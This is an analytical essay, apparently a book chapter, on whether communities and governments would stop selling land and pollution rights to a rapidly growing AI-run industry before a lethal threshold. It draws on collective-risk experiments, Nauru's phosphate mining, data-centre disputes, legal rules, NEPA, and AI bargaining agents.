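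## Whether people stop in time: experiments and past sales

If industry doubled every year, people would have only a few years to notice a physical limit and agree to stop short of it. Researchers have studied a small version of this problem in laboratory games, usually with climate change in mind. Each player can give up some money, and if the group gives up too little, everyone is likely to lose much more.

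### A limit that everyone can see

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues had students play a game in groups of six, starting with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they lost all their remaining money with a probability the researchers had announced beforehand.

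Ten groups played at each level of risk. Five groups reached the target when the probability of loss was 90%, one did at 50%, and none did at 10%.

Some of these groups had little financial reason to fill the fund. A player who pays a fair share of €20 into a successful fund goes home with €20. If nobody pays anything, each player goes home with an average of €36 when the risk is 10%, €20 when it is 50%, and €4 when it is 90%. So the groups that ignored the 10% risk were probably right to, and the 50% groups had nothing to gain on average by filling the fund. The 90% groups had a very good reason to fill it, but half of them still failed, even though they knew the exact target and could watch the payments come in.

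Sellers of concessions could easily confuse these situations. In the earlier example of a million concessions, each sale added far less than a 10% risk, but 900,000 of them together carried a 90% risk.

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports a later study of the same game, which repeated the 90% version and then gave players unequal amounts, from €20 to €60. The poorer players tended to give up a larger share of their money. This is mildly encouraging, because a buyer of concessions might well approach the poorest communities first.

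### When nobody knows where the limit is

Scientists are unlikely to know the exact habitability threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much this uncertainty matters with 500 students in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each, and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each group member. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold number, each member lost €15 from a separate fund of €20.

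In one version the threshold was 150 chips. In the others, the computer picked it at random from a range around 150 after everyone had bought their chips. The students first proposed a target for the group and pledged their own amounts, but they didn't have to keep their pledges.

Consider a player deciding whether to buy one more expensive chip when the rest of the group is doing its share. The chip costs €1 and returns €0.05, for a net cost of €0.95. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width *R*, the chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by 1/*R*. A selfish player therefore buys it only if

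15/*R* > 0.95,

which means that *R* has to be less than about 15.8.

| Threshold | Expected loss that one more chip prevents | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15, if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
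| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed where the calculation predicts it would. In the second row, the other six groups each bought enough chips to have at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. In the last three rows, only one group improved its odds, to 7%.

The students failed to cooperate. Even with the widest range, each of the ten would have finished with €30 if they had all bought every available chip, compared with €20 if they had all bought only the cheap ones. But each student could do slightly better by leaving the expensive chips to the others.

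The same two researchers published an earlier experiment in 2012 that compared a threshold of 150 with a range of 100 to 200. Its results match the top and bottom rows here, so the two papers are best counted as one piece of evidence. It also found that uncertainty about the size of the loss made no difference. If the same holds for concessions, arguments over whether crossing the threshold would kill everybody or only most people would matter less than arguments over where the threshold is.

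The same calculation applies to concessions. In the earlier example, a community refused $1 million once fewer than 100,000 possible thresholds remained, and $10 million once fewer than 10,000 remained.

Sellers would have the same reason to refuse $1 million before the first sale only if scientists ruled out nine-tenths of the possibilities and every other community stopped at the safe end of the range. A rich firm can probably multiply its offer by ten much more easily than scientists can make their estimates ten times more precise.

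People may keep selling even when the range is narrow, because refusing is pointless if everyone else keeps selling. Players in the experiment could reassure each other with pledges, but the pledges were least reliable in the groups that most needed reassurance.

### Warnings that arrive halfway

The students in that experiment decided only once, whereas sellers of concessions would decide over years, and scientists might learn more about the threshold as it got closer. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a test of how such new information affects decisions. It involved 240 people at an Australian university, who played a game much like Milinski's. Groups of six played ten rounds with $40 each, and groups that missed the threshold lost 90% of what they had left. Before the sixth round, some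 of the groups unexpectedly learned that the threshold lay in a narrower range than they had thought.

| What the group knew | Average total paid | Total that would have been best for the group | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold is $120 | $119 | $120 | 90% |
| It is between $0 and $240 | $101 | $107 | 42% |
| The range narrows to $84–$156 halfway through | $109 | $156 | 38% |
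| The range narrows to $108–$132 halfway through | $124 | $132 | 61% |

Groups that didn't know the threshold seem to have cooperated rather well and often lost because safety was so expensive, although Hurlstone and colleagues treat the drop from 90% to 42% as evidence that uncertainty undermines cooperation. By their figures, such a group could be completely safe only by paying $240, all the money it had. The best compromise was to pay about $107 and accept a 56% risk, and the groups paid almost that much. Purely selfish players would have paid about $11 in total.

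This makes the results from the groups with a vague warning more worrying. Once they knew that the threshold was at most $156, they could afford to guarantee their safety and had good reason to, but they paid only $109 on average. Extinction is more like this case than the one where the threshold could still be anywhere in the full range, because a group of sellers that could guarantee its safety would have an overwhelming reason to do so.

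Groups that received the precise warning paid significantly more than groups that received none. Their chance of avoiding the loss was also higher, at 61% compared with 42%. That difference was not statistically significant, but with only ten groups of each kind the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers also tested the groups with a known threshold after all the others and didn't assign players to them at random, which is a small weakness in the design.

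Even with the precise warning, most groups aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which left a 50% chance of disaster. Only two of the ten groups paid the $132 that would have removed the danger, although it would have cost each player just $2 more than a fair share of $120. People would be making the same mistake if they treated a best estimate of the habitability threshold as a safe limit.

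Researchers have also used these games to look for ways to help groups succeed. In a 2011 version described by Hurlstone and colleagues, players also had to reach a smaller target by the middle of the game, which slightly improved their chances of reaching the final one. In another, letting players announce their intentions greatly increased success, partly because rich players could signal that they would make up for the poor ones. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also found that talking helped, and that larger groups succeeded less often. Talking didn't change the behaviour of committed free riders, but it helped the more generous players keep paying when their group had fallen behind.

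A threshold also seems to encourage some restraint even when nobody knows where it is. Groups that face an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups that know there is none and that the damage just gets worse. People might therefore restrain themselves less if, as Growiec and Prettner assume, the danger rose steadily.

### What the games leave out

*How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (2026), a review of 165 sources, says economic games have improved our understanding of cooperation by simplifying the conflict between individual and shared interests. These simplifications matter a lot for concessions, and they don't all bias the results in the same direction.

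The players risk only a few dozen euros or dollars, and many of them are students. People who thought they were about to die would presumably try harder. But six or ten players can follow what everyone in their group does. A million communities couldn't keep track of each other this way, and the results on group size suggest that they would do worse.

Players in the games lose their money if they do nothing, but a community that does nothing keeps its farmland, and disaster comes only if people sign contracts. People tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so sellers may be more cautious than the players were.

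Perhaps the most important omission from the laboratory groups is a buyer who gains from a group's failure and tries to cause it. An AI-run firm could raise its offers, approach the most willing sellers first, and give each one a deadline too short for discussion. The experiments on exclusive contracts did include a party who tried to divide the others, but their participants risked losing a bargain rather than a habitable world.

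### An island that sold its interior

The high interior of Nauru, a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres, used to hold some of the world's richest deposits of phosphate, a fertiliser. Mining stripped about four-fifths of the island and left jagged limestone pillars. Nauruans received payment throughout, so Nauru is closer than any laboratory game to a compensated concession carried to completion.

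For the first sixty years, however, they had little power to refuse. Germany, which had annexed the island, gave the phosphate rights to a British-run company in 1900. Landowners received a royalty that started at half a penny a ton. Australia took the island during the First World War. In 1919 Australia, Britain and New Zealand agreed to put the deposits under a board of three commissioners, one from each country. The commissioners supplied Nauru's phosphate to farmers in the three countries for less than the world price, so those farmers got much of the benefit. These payments don't satisfy premise 2, because a royalty that owners can't refuse isn't evidence that they are better off.

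The islanders gained a real negotiating position only in the 1960s, as independence approached. Their elected council argued that the three governments should restore the land they had mined. The International Court of Justice's 1992 judgment *Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru (Nauru v. Australia)* describes the negotiations. In 1966 the Nauruan delegation put the cost of restoration at 91 million Australian dollars and proposed that the governments share it in proportion to what they had gained from the phosphate. Nauru would take responsibility for restoring any land mined later, provided it received the full economic benefit.

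The governments wanted a clause stating that the money on offer would cover rehabilitation or resettlement, but the Nauruans wouldn't drop their claim. Although both sides knew about the damage and had discussed it for two years, the agreement they signed in November 1967 transferred the industry to Nauru and didn't mention restoring the land.

Nauru became independent in January 1968 and continued mining phosphate. A few weeks earlier its leader, Hammer DeRoburt, had told a United Nations committee that mined land "would be totally unusable" and that the phosphate would run out in about 25 years. He was confident that the revenue would pay to restore the land and that a long-term investment fund would provide for future generations.

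This makes independent Nauru a poor example of the tyranny of small decisions. Its leaders knew how much land mining would destroy and roughly when it would end, so they chose the total damage, whereas nobody planned the loss of New England's marshes. They resembled a united community that owns everything it sells, except that the damage was easy to see.

Individual landowners still had to sign leases. But Nauru's *Lands Act 1976* has a section on what happens when a minority of owners refuses, which suggests that one reluctant family couldn't always keep its land out of the mines.

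### The case against Australia

In May 1989 Nauru sued Australia at the International Court of Justice over the land mined before independence. It accused Australia of breaching its duties as a trustee and violating the Nauruans' right to control their own natural wealth. Australia replied that the Nauruans had given up any such claim in 1967 by signing the agreement and in DeRoburt's speech.

The court rejected this defence in June 1992. It found that the Nauruan authorities had never clearly and unequivocally waived their claims. According to notes from a meeting in May 1967, they intended to maintain the claim even if the governments didn't press them to withdraw it. The ruling allowed the case to proceed but didn't decide whether Australia owed anything.

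The two countries settled before the court could decide. PacLII's *Agreement between Australia and the Republic of Nauru* (1993) required Australia to pay A$57 million by the end of August 1994 and another A$50 million over twenty years, adjusted for inflation. Australia continued to deny any responsibility for restoring the land. Nauru agreed to make no further claims against Australia, Britain or New Zealand over the mining.

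The A$107 million settlement was more than the 1966 estimate of A$91 million, but Australian prices had risen roughly sevenfold in between, so in real terms it covered about a sixth of the estimate. Nauru did better than most communities could expect to, because it had become a state that could sue, it could identify who had done the damage, and the country it sued still existed. People harmed by a million separate concessions would find it much harder to bring a case, and nobody could bring one after human extinction.

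### What happened to the money

The investment fund bought property abroad, including a 52-storey office tower in Melbourne, and was worth more than A$1 billion at its peak. Mismanagement and corruption then destroyed most of it. The government borrowed against what was left, and in 2004 creditors took the tower and other Australian properties. The country was close to bankruptcy and had little phosphate left to sell. In 2008, workers began breaking up the rock pillars to restore the land, forty years after DeRoburt said that steps to pay for the restoration were under way.

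Nauru sold something permanent for money that it failed to keep. A household above the aquifer takes the same risk when it exchanges its farm for shares or savings. On the day it signs, the household may receive more than the lowest price it would accept, but the money may still not support its grandchildren.

But selling the phosphate needn't have ended this way. In 1956 the British administration of what is now Kiribati set up a similar fund with money from phosphate on the nearby island of Banaba, and that fund still exists and is worth more than A$1 billion. Nauruans might also have chosen mining even if they had known how badly their own fund would do. For a few years their incomes were among the highest in the world, and they might reasonably have preferred that to farming and fishing on a tiny island with occasional severe droughts.

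Nauru's people never came close to extinction. About 12,000 people live there, mostly on the coast, and they import nearly all their food. In the 1960s Australia also offered to resettle them on Curtis Island, off Queensland, but they refused because Australia wouldn't let them govern it as a separate nation. Imports and resettlement both depended on the rest of the world remaining habitable. Nauruans couldn't import food if every farming district had sold its land, or resettle if the climate had failed everywhere.

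### Bargaining over data centres

AI companies already need land, power and often cooling water, and local governments decide whether to let them build. The deals between them show how local bargaining works, but they are not evidence of a threat to habitability, because people still run these companies and data centres account for only about a quarter of one per cent of the world's energy use.

The payment usually takes the form of tax revenue and jobs rather than money for each household. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, has collected enough tax from them to lower the rate homeowners pay. But by 2025 more than thirty American states exempted data-centre equipment from sales tax, largely because they feared that developers would otherwise build elsewhere. Competition between states can reduce the payment without the kind of threat the firm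 used in the three valleys.

Communities mostly decide on one site at a time, and some refuse. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large data-centre complex called Project Blue. Residents had packed public meetings to object, mainly because of the water and electricity it would use in a desert. The same month, St Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year after residents opposed a project near the city's drinking-water wells. In both places, people also resented that the developers wouldn't name the company that would use the site.

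Local refusal doesn't always stop a project. The Tucson site lay outside the city limits, and Pima County had already agreed to sell the land. The developer went ahead under the county's rules with a design that needed much less cooling water, and by December it had state approval for its electricity contract. When Microsoft dropped a plan in Caledonia, Wisconsin, that October after local opposition, it said it would look for another site in the area. The refusals brought some benefit to the communities involved, and Tucson's probably saved a lot of water. But they may have done little to reduce the total number of data centres, which is what would matter if there were a threshold.

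People also organised mostly over local problems such as water, noise, electricity bills and the loss of open land. A plant that was quiet, used no local water and paid generously might face much less resistance, even if it added just as much heat to the planet.

Still, the refusals are evidence against the idea that people will sell anything if the offer is good enough. Communities found out about secret projects, shared information with other towns and persuaded elected councils to turn down revenue. When a council negotiates in public for a whole city, it is also harder for a developer to divide residents by offering them different terms, as the seller did in the 2009 *Naked Exclusion* experiment.

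Some individual owners refuse too. According to press reports in early 2026, a Pennsylvania farmer turned down more than $15 million from developers who wanted to build data centres on his land. Instead, he sold the development rights to a conservation programme for about $2 million, so later owners can't build there either. His reservation price was evidently far above the farm's market value. But his choice protects only his 261 acres, and developers can still make offers to other landowners.

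## Rules that could halt the sales

The Pennsylvania farmer's deal restricts every later owner of his fields. A government can put the same restriction on a whole country's farmland. It can also keep the sales legal but raise their cost or cap the total damage they may do.

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes these options by what a buyer has to do. Under a *property rule*, the buyer must pay a price the owner accepts. Under a *liability rule*, the buyer can proceed without the owner's agreement by paying a sum set by a court or an official. Under a rule of *inalienability*, the owner can't sell even to a willing buyer. A property rule covers the land above the aquifer, but no rule covers the heat that reaches people a continent away, so the firm owes them nothing.

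### Charging for the damage

Calabresi and Melamed imagine that Taney wants to sell his land to Chase, a polluter. The sale would hurt many neighbours, who can't organise to pay Taney to refuse. The state could tax the sale at its estimate of the neighbours' losses. For the first of the million concessions in the earlier example, the tax would be $80 billion, so a firm that expected to make $5 million from the site would not buy it.

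But a firm whose plant produces a lot of heat and a lot of money might simply pay. Suppose that the lethal amount of waste heat is equally likely to be anything up to 20,000 terawatts, about a thousand times what people produce now. The expected damage from one more watt is then

*Nv*/*R*,

where *N* is the number of people, *v* is the value of each life, and *R* is the number of watts left before 20,000 terawatts. At first this comes to $4 a watt. Paid in instalments at 5% interest, that is a little over 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, much less than most households in rich countries pay for electricity.

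The charge rises as *R* shrinks. If a plant is worth $40 a watt to its owner after all other costs, firms will keep building until only 2,000 terawatts are left, by which point there is a 90% chance that the heat has passed the limit. Hardly anyone would have agreed to that total risk, even though every owner has paid for the part they added. The $10 million used for *v* is based on what people want in return for accepting small risks. On Jones's figures, no payment could make up for more than about an 18% chance of death, a risk that industry would reach at 3,600 terawatts. A government could raise the charge steeply enough to stop industry there, but it would then be choosing a total, which it could do directly.

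The charge also depends on the scientists' range for the limit. If they thought the limit might be as high as 200,000 terawatts, the first charge would be only 40 cents a watt. Officials who saw no good evidence of a limit might charge nothing. Fast growth also weakens a charge. If the amount that firms will pay for a site doubles every year and legislators review the charge every five years, by the next review the charge will have fallen about 97% relative to what firms will pay.

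Charges work better than fixed limits when damage rises gradually, as in Growiec and Prettner's model, because a charge set slightly too low then does only slightly more harm. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that fixing a quantity tends to be safer than fixing a price when damage rises steeply, and a lethal threshold is an extreme case of this.

### Fixing the total

Under a cap, a government issues a limited number of allowances and lets people trade them. If all countries agreed to limit waste heat to 200 terawatts, ten times today's amount, equal shares would give each of 8 billion people 25 kilowatts. Someone who used 5 kilowatts could lease the other 20 to industry. If firms would pay $40 for the permanent right to use a watt, they would pay about $2 a year to lease one, so this person would receive about $40,000 a year.

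Under the cap, people would still be selling something to AI-run industry, but one more lease would only move heat from one place to another, so a household would be right to think its own lease made no difference to the planet. The cap would also give heat an owner who could charge more as room for it became scarce, as the owners of farmland can when land is scarce. The atmosphere has no such owner now.

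People's incomes depend heavily on who gets the allowances. Calabresi and Melamed note that a society can give a right away and pay its holders to limit their use of it, or it can make people buy the right. If governments gave all the heat allowances to existing firms, the cap would protect the planet just as well, but nobody else would receive the $40,000. People who sold their allowances permanently could lose the money, as Nauru did, and have no allowances left to lease.

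A cap on heat alone would encourage firms to switch from nuclear plants to solar panels, which need far more land, so farmland would need its own cap. Every dangerous pollutant would need one too. Nobody can choose a sensible cap for a chemical whose effects are unknown, so governments would probably have to forbid its release until somebody had tested it.

### Leaving a margin

In 1952 the economist S. V. Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a way to choose a limit when nobody can calculate the best one. Some resources, such as a species or an aquifer, can't recover once they fall below a certain point. He thought society should normally keep enough of such a resource to stay well above that point, a rule he called a *safe minimum standard*. For concessions, this means setting the cap below the lowest threshold that scientists consider possible. In Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment, most groups that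 received the precise warning aimed for the middle of the range instead.

The standard works only if scientists can rule out low thresholds. If the first concession might be lethal, the standard forbids all of them. Scientists can rule out many low thresholds for waste heat. The 200 terawatts in the example would add 0.4 watts per square metre, a small fraction of what greenhouse gases already add. But they may not be able to call any amount of a new chemical safe.

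A government also has to count the concessions themselves rather than wait for harm to appear. With a five-year delay and yearly doubling, as in the earlier pollution example, the damage already inevitable is 32 times the visible damage. If a rule stopped all sales once visible damage reached a tenth of the lethal amount, more than three times the lethal amount would already be inevitable.

Later economists added an exception for cases where keeping to the standard would be unacceptably expensive. This exception is dangerous in a fast-growing economy. If industry could double every year, holding it at its present size would mean giving up extra output equal to what it produces now by the end of the first year, and three times that by the end of the second. Firms could ask for an exception every year and have a better case each time.

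### Forbidding the sale

Calabresi and Melamed prefer a ban to a tax when the harm so plainly exceeds the gain that no buyer would pay the tax, because working out the exact amount would be a waste of effort. They also think a ban can be right when officials have no acceptable way to price the harm. Their main examples are people who sell a kidney or sell themselves into slavery, which distresses others in a way that is hard to measure in dollars. A small chance of ending humanity is hard to measure for a different reason, since any figure is largely a guess.

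People may also want a ban to protect them from themselves, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast. Calabresi and Melamed see a bill of rights in the same way. A united community would have a reason to pass such a law if accepting every good offer would leave it worse off. It would need to make the law hard to repeal, because the next offer would be a reason to repeal it.

A ban prevents deals that would have made people better off. In the example of a million concessions, the lost payments average $112 per person, which is very little to give up to avoid a 90% chance of death. But the sale may be worth far more than average to a family with a failing well and a child who needs an operation. Calabresi and Melamed warn that bans make some groups richer and others poorer, whatever the official reason for them. For example, planners may preserve open land in the name of the poor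 when doing so mainly benefits suburban residents, whose houses gain value. A ban on selling farmland to industry would similarly keep food cheap for people in cities at the farmers' expense.

Taxpayers could compensate the farmers. The tax would have to be compulsory, because a voluntary collection would have the same free-rider problem as a pledge drive for Ithaca's trains.

The law must also cover more than sales. A firm that can't buy a field might rent it or buy the company that owns it, and it can heat the air from land it already has. So the ban has to apply to what anyone does on the land. Even then, a government might take the fields by compulsory purchase and give them to industry, since a rule against private sales needn't limit the state.

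### Deciding together

Nobody asked Kahn's travellers whether Ithaca should have trains. Similarly, no single contract lets people decide whether to accept all the concessions together, but a vote on the whole programme would.

A vote protects people much better when the buyer has to treat them equally, as the three valleys show. With separate offers, the firm could buy all of them for 14. Suppose the valleys instead vote on whether they will all sell, and a majority binds everyone. If the firm has to offer every valley the same price, it again can't afford to buy. But if it can offer different terms, it can promise 10 to each of two valleys, give the third nothing, and keep 1.

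Contracts that depend on what others do might also help. If the valleys draw up a pact not to sell that takes effect only when all three sign, the firm can pay one valley 10 to stay out of it and then buy the others for 2 each, just as before. A pact that takes effect with any two signatures is stronger. If two valleys sign before the firm arrives, the firm would have to pay the third 10 for land worth only 7 to it, so it doesn't buy. If the firm arrives first, it can still buy one valley for 10. The remaining two could then sign and keep 6 each, so the firm has to pay one of them 6 before it can buy the last for 2. It spends 18 and still makes 3. Neighbours therefore have a good reason to sign such a pact before anyone makes an offer.

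A household's contract of sale could require the buyer to return the land if firms buy more than 300,000 concessions worldwide. This would give firms a reason to stop at 300,000, but they could offer more money for a contract without the clause. And if the buyer has already covered a field in concrete, it won't produce food for decades after the household gets it back.

In a worldwide vote, a bare majority could accept a large risk of death on behalf of people who would refuse it at any price. Requiring a large majority would reduce this problem, but future generations still couldn't vote. Voters may also get the facts wrong, but they would at least be considering the combined effect of all the sales. A household pricing its own sale has no reason to consider that, even if it is well informed.

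### Cumulative effects in United States law

Federal officials in the United States once had to consider something like this total. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions, which can include granting permits. Regulations from 1978 required agencies to count each project's effects together with those of other past, present and foreseeable projects, no matter who was responsible. The definition in *Cumulative impact* (2010), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, is very close to Kahn's idea because it includes harm from "individually minor but collectively significant actions".

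Even this definition couldn't stop a sale. NEPA requires agencies to consider environmental effects but not to reach any particular decision, so an agency could report that a series of permits would ruin a region and then grant the next one. A household's sale to a private firm didn't need a review unless the project involved the federal government, for instance through a permit or funding.

The first Trump administration repealed the definition of cumulative effects in 2020. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), agencies also had to leave out effects that would happen regardless of the project. Every seller of a concession can make a similar excuse, that if the firm can get its water in the next valley, the damage will happen anyway and no single permit is responsible for it. The Biden administration brought cumulative effects back in 2022.

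The second Trump administration then withdrew the regulations altogether. The White House Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) had written them under an order that President Carter signed in 1977, and President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. CEQ concluded in an interim rule published that February, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), that without the order it might have no authority to bind other agencies. It made the withdrawal final, without changes, on 8 January 2026 in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026).

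Between the two rules, the Supreme Court decided a case about an 88-mile railway in Utah that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. A lower court had faulted the railway's regulator for not studying the effects of extra drilling at one end of the route and extra refining at the other. The justices reversed that ruling 8–0 on 29 May 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. Three of the eight agreed only with the result. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) explains that an agency needn't study the effects of projects that are separate in time or place from the one before it, or that lie outside its control. Courts must also defer substantially to the agency's judgement. The law firm Perkins Coie thinks the ruling breaks little new ground (*Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting”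 NEPA Decision*), whereas Kranz and Perls say it narrowed the scope of reviews.

NEPA remains in force, but no regulation now requires all federal agencies to study cumulative effects. Each agency follows its own procedures, and many rewrote theirs in the summer of 2025. A federal agency deciding on one cooling plant in the farming district could probably treat plants in a thousand other districts as separate projects and leave their effects out of its study. An agency can still choose to add up the effects of many projects, and some state laws, including California's, require state and local officials to do so. According to Pillsbury, another law firm, Congress has shown renewed interest in changing NEPA further.

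### AI agents that bargain for everyone

If 8 billion people can't negotiate over every concession, perhaps software could do it for them. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier proposes that each person have an AI agent that knows their wishes and makes deals with other people's agents. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Under his proposal, a delivery company would pay to send a diesel truck down a street where a child has asthma, or choose another route. A billionaire who wanted a public beach for a private party would have to make an offer to every person he shut out. If a factory planned to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately form a coalition and name one price.

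Such a coalition would be a strong defence against a buyer who tries to split the sellers. The three valleys' agents could agree to refuse within moments of the firm's first call. This would help the sellers, but whether it would help everyone else depends on who holds the rights at the start. Krier would begin with the rights that courts have already established and leave changes to democratic politics. Existing law rarely gives a person a right to refuse heat from a distant plant, so outsiders' agents would have to pay the firm not to build, and each outsider would be as tempted as before to let the others pay.

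If everyone had a legal right to refuse, a firm would need 8 billion consents for each plant, though AI agents might be able to handle the messages. The result would resemble the charge on heat, with each agent estimating the danger to its own user. But many of these agents would probably run on copies of a few AI systems, so if one underestimated the danger, a billion others might too.

Krier himself discusses several weaknesses. A poor farmer may sell pollution rights cheaply because they need cash, and a resident may block a deal for everyone by demanding an absurd price. To deal with absurd demands, he suggests a bargaining club, in which members privately enter the lowest amount they would accept and software combines these into a single offer. He thinks members would have no reason to exaggerate, because everyone gets the same price. That is true if nobody's entry can affect the price,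 but a member whose entry helps to raise it still has some reason to exaggerate.

Another of his safeguards could make concessions harder to refuse. He wants a group that blocks a project to compensate the wider public for what it loses. Calabresi and Melamed describe a similar rule, under which people can stop a polluter if they compensate him. If a plant above the aquifer would bring the public $5 million in benefits, the four hundred households would owe $12,500 each for refusing to sell. That amount would grow as machines became more productive.

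Krier would let people settle some matters with money, but he leaves others to community decisions in which everyone gets an equal vote, and he wants the state to forbid catastrophic risks outright, such as a released pathogen or a simple recipe for nuclear weapons. Slow damage from honest purchases is harder to classify. Each plant looks like the diesel truck, whose harm people can price, but a million plants could be as deadly as the pathogen. An agent that considers one plant at a time would therefore put the damage in the wrong category.

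The other proposal, *The Coasean Singularity*, covers a narrower range of participants. It mostly discusses consumers and digital markets, and explicitly sets superintelligent AI aside. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to make searching, negotiating and writing contracts much cheaper. An agent can hold many negotiations at once without tiring, so it might start bargaining over a summer rental more than a year ahead. These changes would mainly improve deals between a buyer and a seller, but they would also let a firm seeking concessions approach every landowner in the world at the same time.

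Shahidi and colleagues acknowledge that agents can make each user better off while making the overall result worse. When job applications take almost no effort to write with AI, employers receive so many that they struggle to find the right person. Governments might face a similar flood if everybody's agent objected to every plant. The CEQ rule drew about 108,000 public submissions, but some 90,000 were form letters. The council counted only 457 unique comments, and none of them changed its conclusion.

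Buyers can use agents too. Shahidi and colleagues mention that Disney bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously so that owners wouldn't raise their prices. An AI-run firm could buy through thousands of identities to hide how much it already owned. Multiple identities could also corrupt a vote by agents, so the system would need a reliable way to confirm that each voter is a different human being, such as the iris scans the chapter describes. If some countries had already given AI systems legal rights, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story, even a perfect scan wouldn't settle who should be allowed to vote.

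The two proposals also differ on whether agents would serve rich and poor equally. Krier suggests they would, noting that a billionaire's phone is no better than yours. Shahidi and colleagues say an agent might perform better with more computing power, in which case it could cost more when more is at stake. That could favor the firm buying the concessions, which would own a great deal of computing power.

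Agents might be most useful to humanity by helping it choose one cap. They could explain the evidence to each person and run a worldwide vote at low cost. People would then need to negotiate the total once every few years instead of negotiating over each plant.

### Countries that stay out

A charge, a cap or a ban in one country does little if firms can build in another. If industry doubles every year, a country with 1% of the world's industry could match today's world total in less than seven years. Governments know that a neighbour may take the investment they refuse, as American states know with data centres. A country that sold concessions while all others refused would collect all the payments but bear only its share of the damage.

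The 1987 Montreal Protocol is the best reason to think that countries can cooperate anyway. It committed its members to phase out gases that destroy the ozone layer, and restricted their trade in those gases with countries that stayed out. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined. In 2018, scientists measuring the air reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell. But chemists had found affordable substitutes for most uses of these gases, whereas industry cannot avoid releasing heat.

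Trade restrictions would probably work better early in an industrial explosion than later. A single country would struggle to build robots without imported chips and minerals, but once its machines could make everything they needed at home, a boycott would hardly slow them. Someone would then have to shut the plants down by force, and a country whose industry had grown a hundredfold could have an army to match. A global cap would be much easier to enforce if countries adopted it while they still depended on each other's factories.

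### Buying the people who make the rules

Large firms could also try to change the rules. An official who controls the cap seems harder to win over with money than a household, because selling one concession adds almost nothing to a household's own risk of death, while abolishing the cap would expose the official to nearly the whole risk. An official who believed in the threshold and had no bunker should refuse any bribe.

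But firms can ask officials to raise the cap a little at a time instead of abolishing it. Suppose the cap is 500,000 concessions, firms have used all of it, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the next 500,000. Firms ask a legislature to allow 1,000 more, which has a 1 in 500 chance of killing everyone. A legislator who values their own life at $10 million bears an expected cost of $20,000. Bribing a majority of a 500-member legislature at $1 million each costs $251 million. If each new site is worth $5 million, the firms gain $5 billion. After 400 such votes, the cap is at 900,000. Like the sellers, the legislators are making one small decision after another. Even the last vote, with about a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone, has an expected cost of only about $100,000 to each of them, a tenth of the bribe.

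The payments could be legal. Firms might make campaign donations, offer well-paid jobs, or provide most of the government's tax revenue. A state that depended on revenue from a heat charge would lose income if it reduced the heat. Constitutional limits help only while someone enforces them, and Krier notes that nobody outside the state can force a ruler to keep a promise. He hopes that public records and automated audits would deter corruption, but this assumes that the auditors are independent of the firms.

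Firms would have some trouble cooperating too. If a higher cap benefits all of them, each would prefer that its competitors pay the bribes. This protects the public as long as there are many firms and they really act separately.

Requiring the agreement of many governments would protect a cap more reliably. If 190 legislatures of the same size all had to approve an increase, bribing them would cost nearly $48 billion. Firms would lose money on an extra 1,000 concessions and would have to ask for almost 10,000 at a time to break even. An increase that large would carry a risk of about 2%, which more people would notice and oppose. The rule would also make it very hard to raise a cap that turned out to be needlessly low, and people who could have earned a living from the extra concessions would lose that income.
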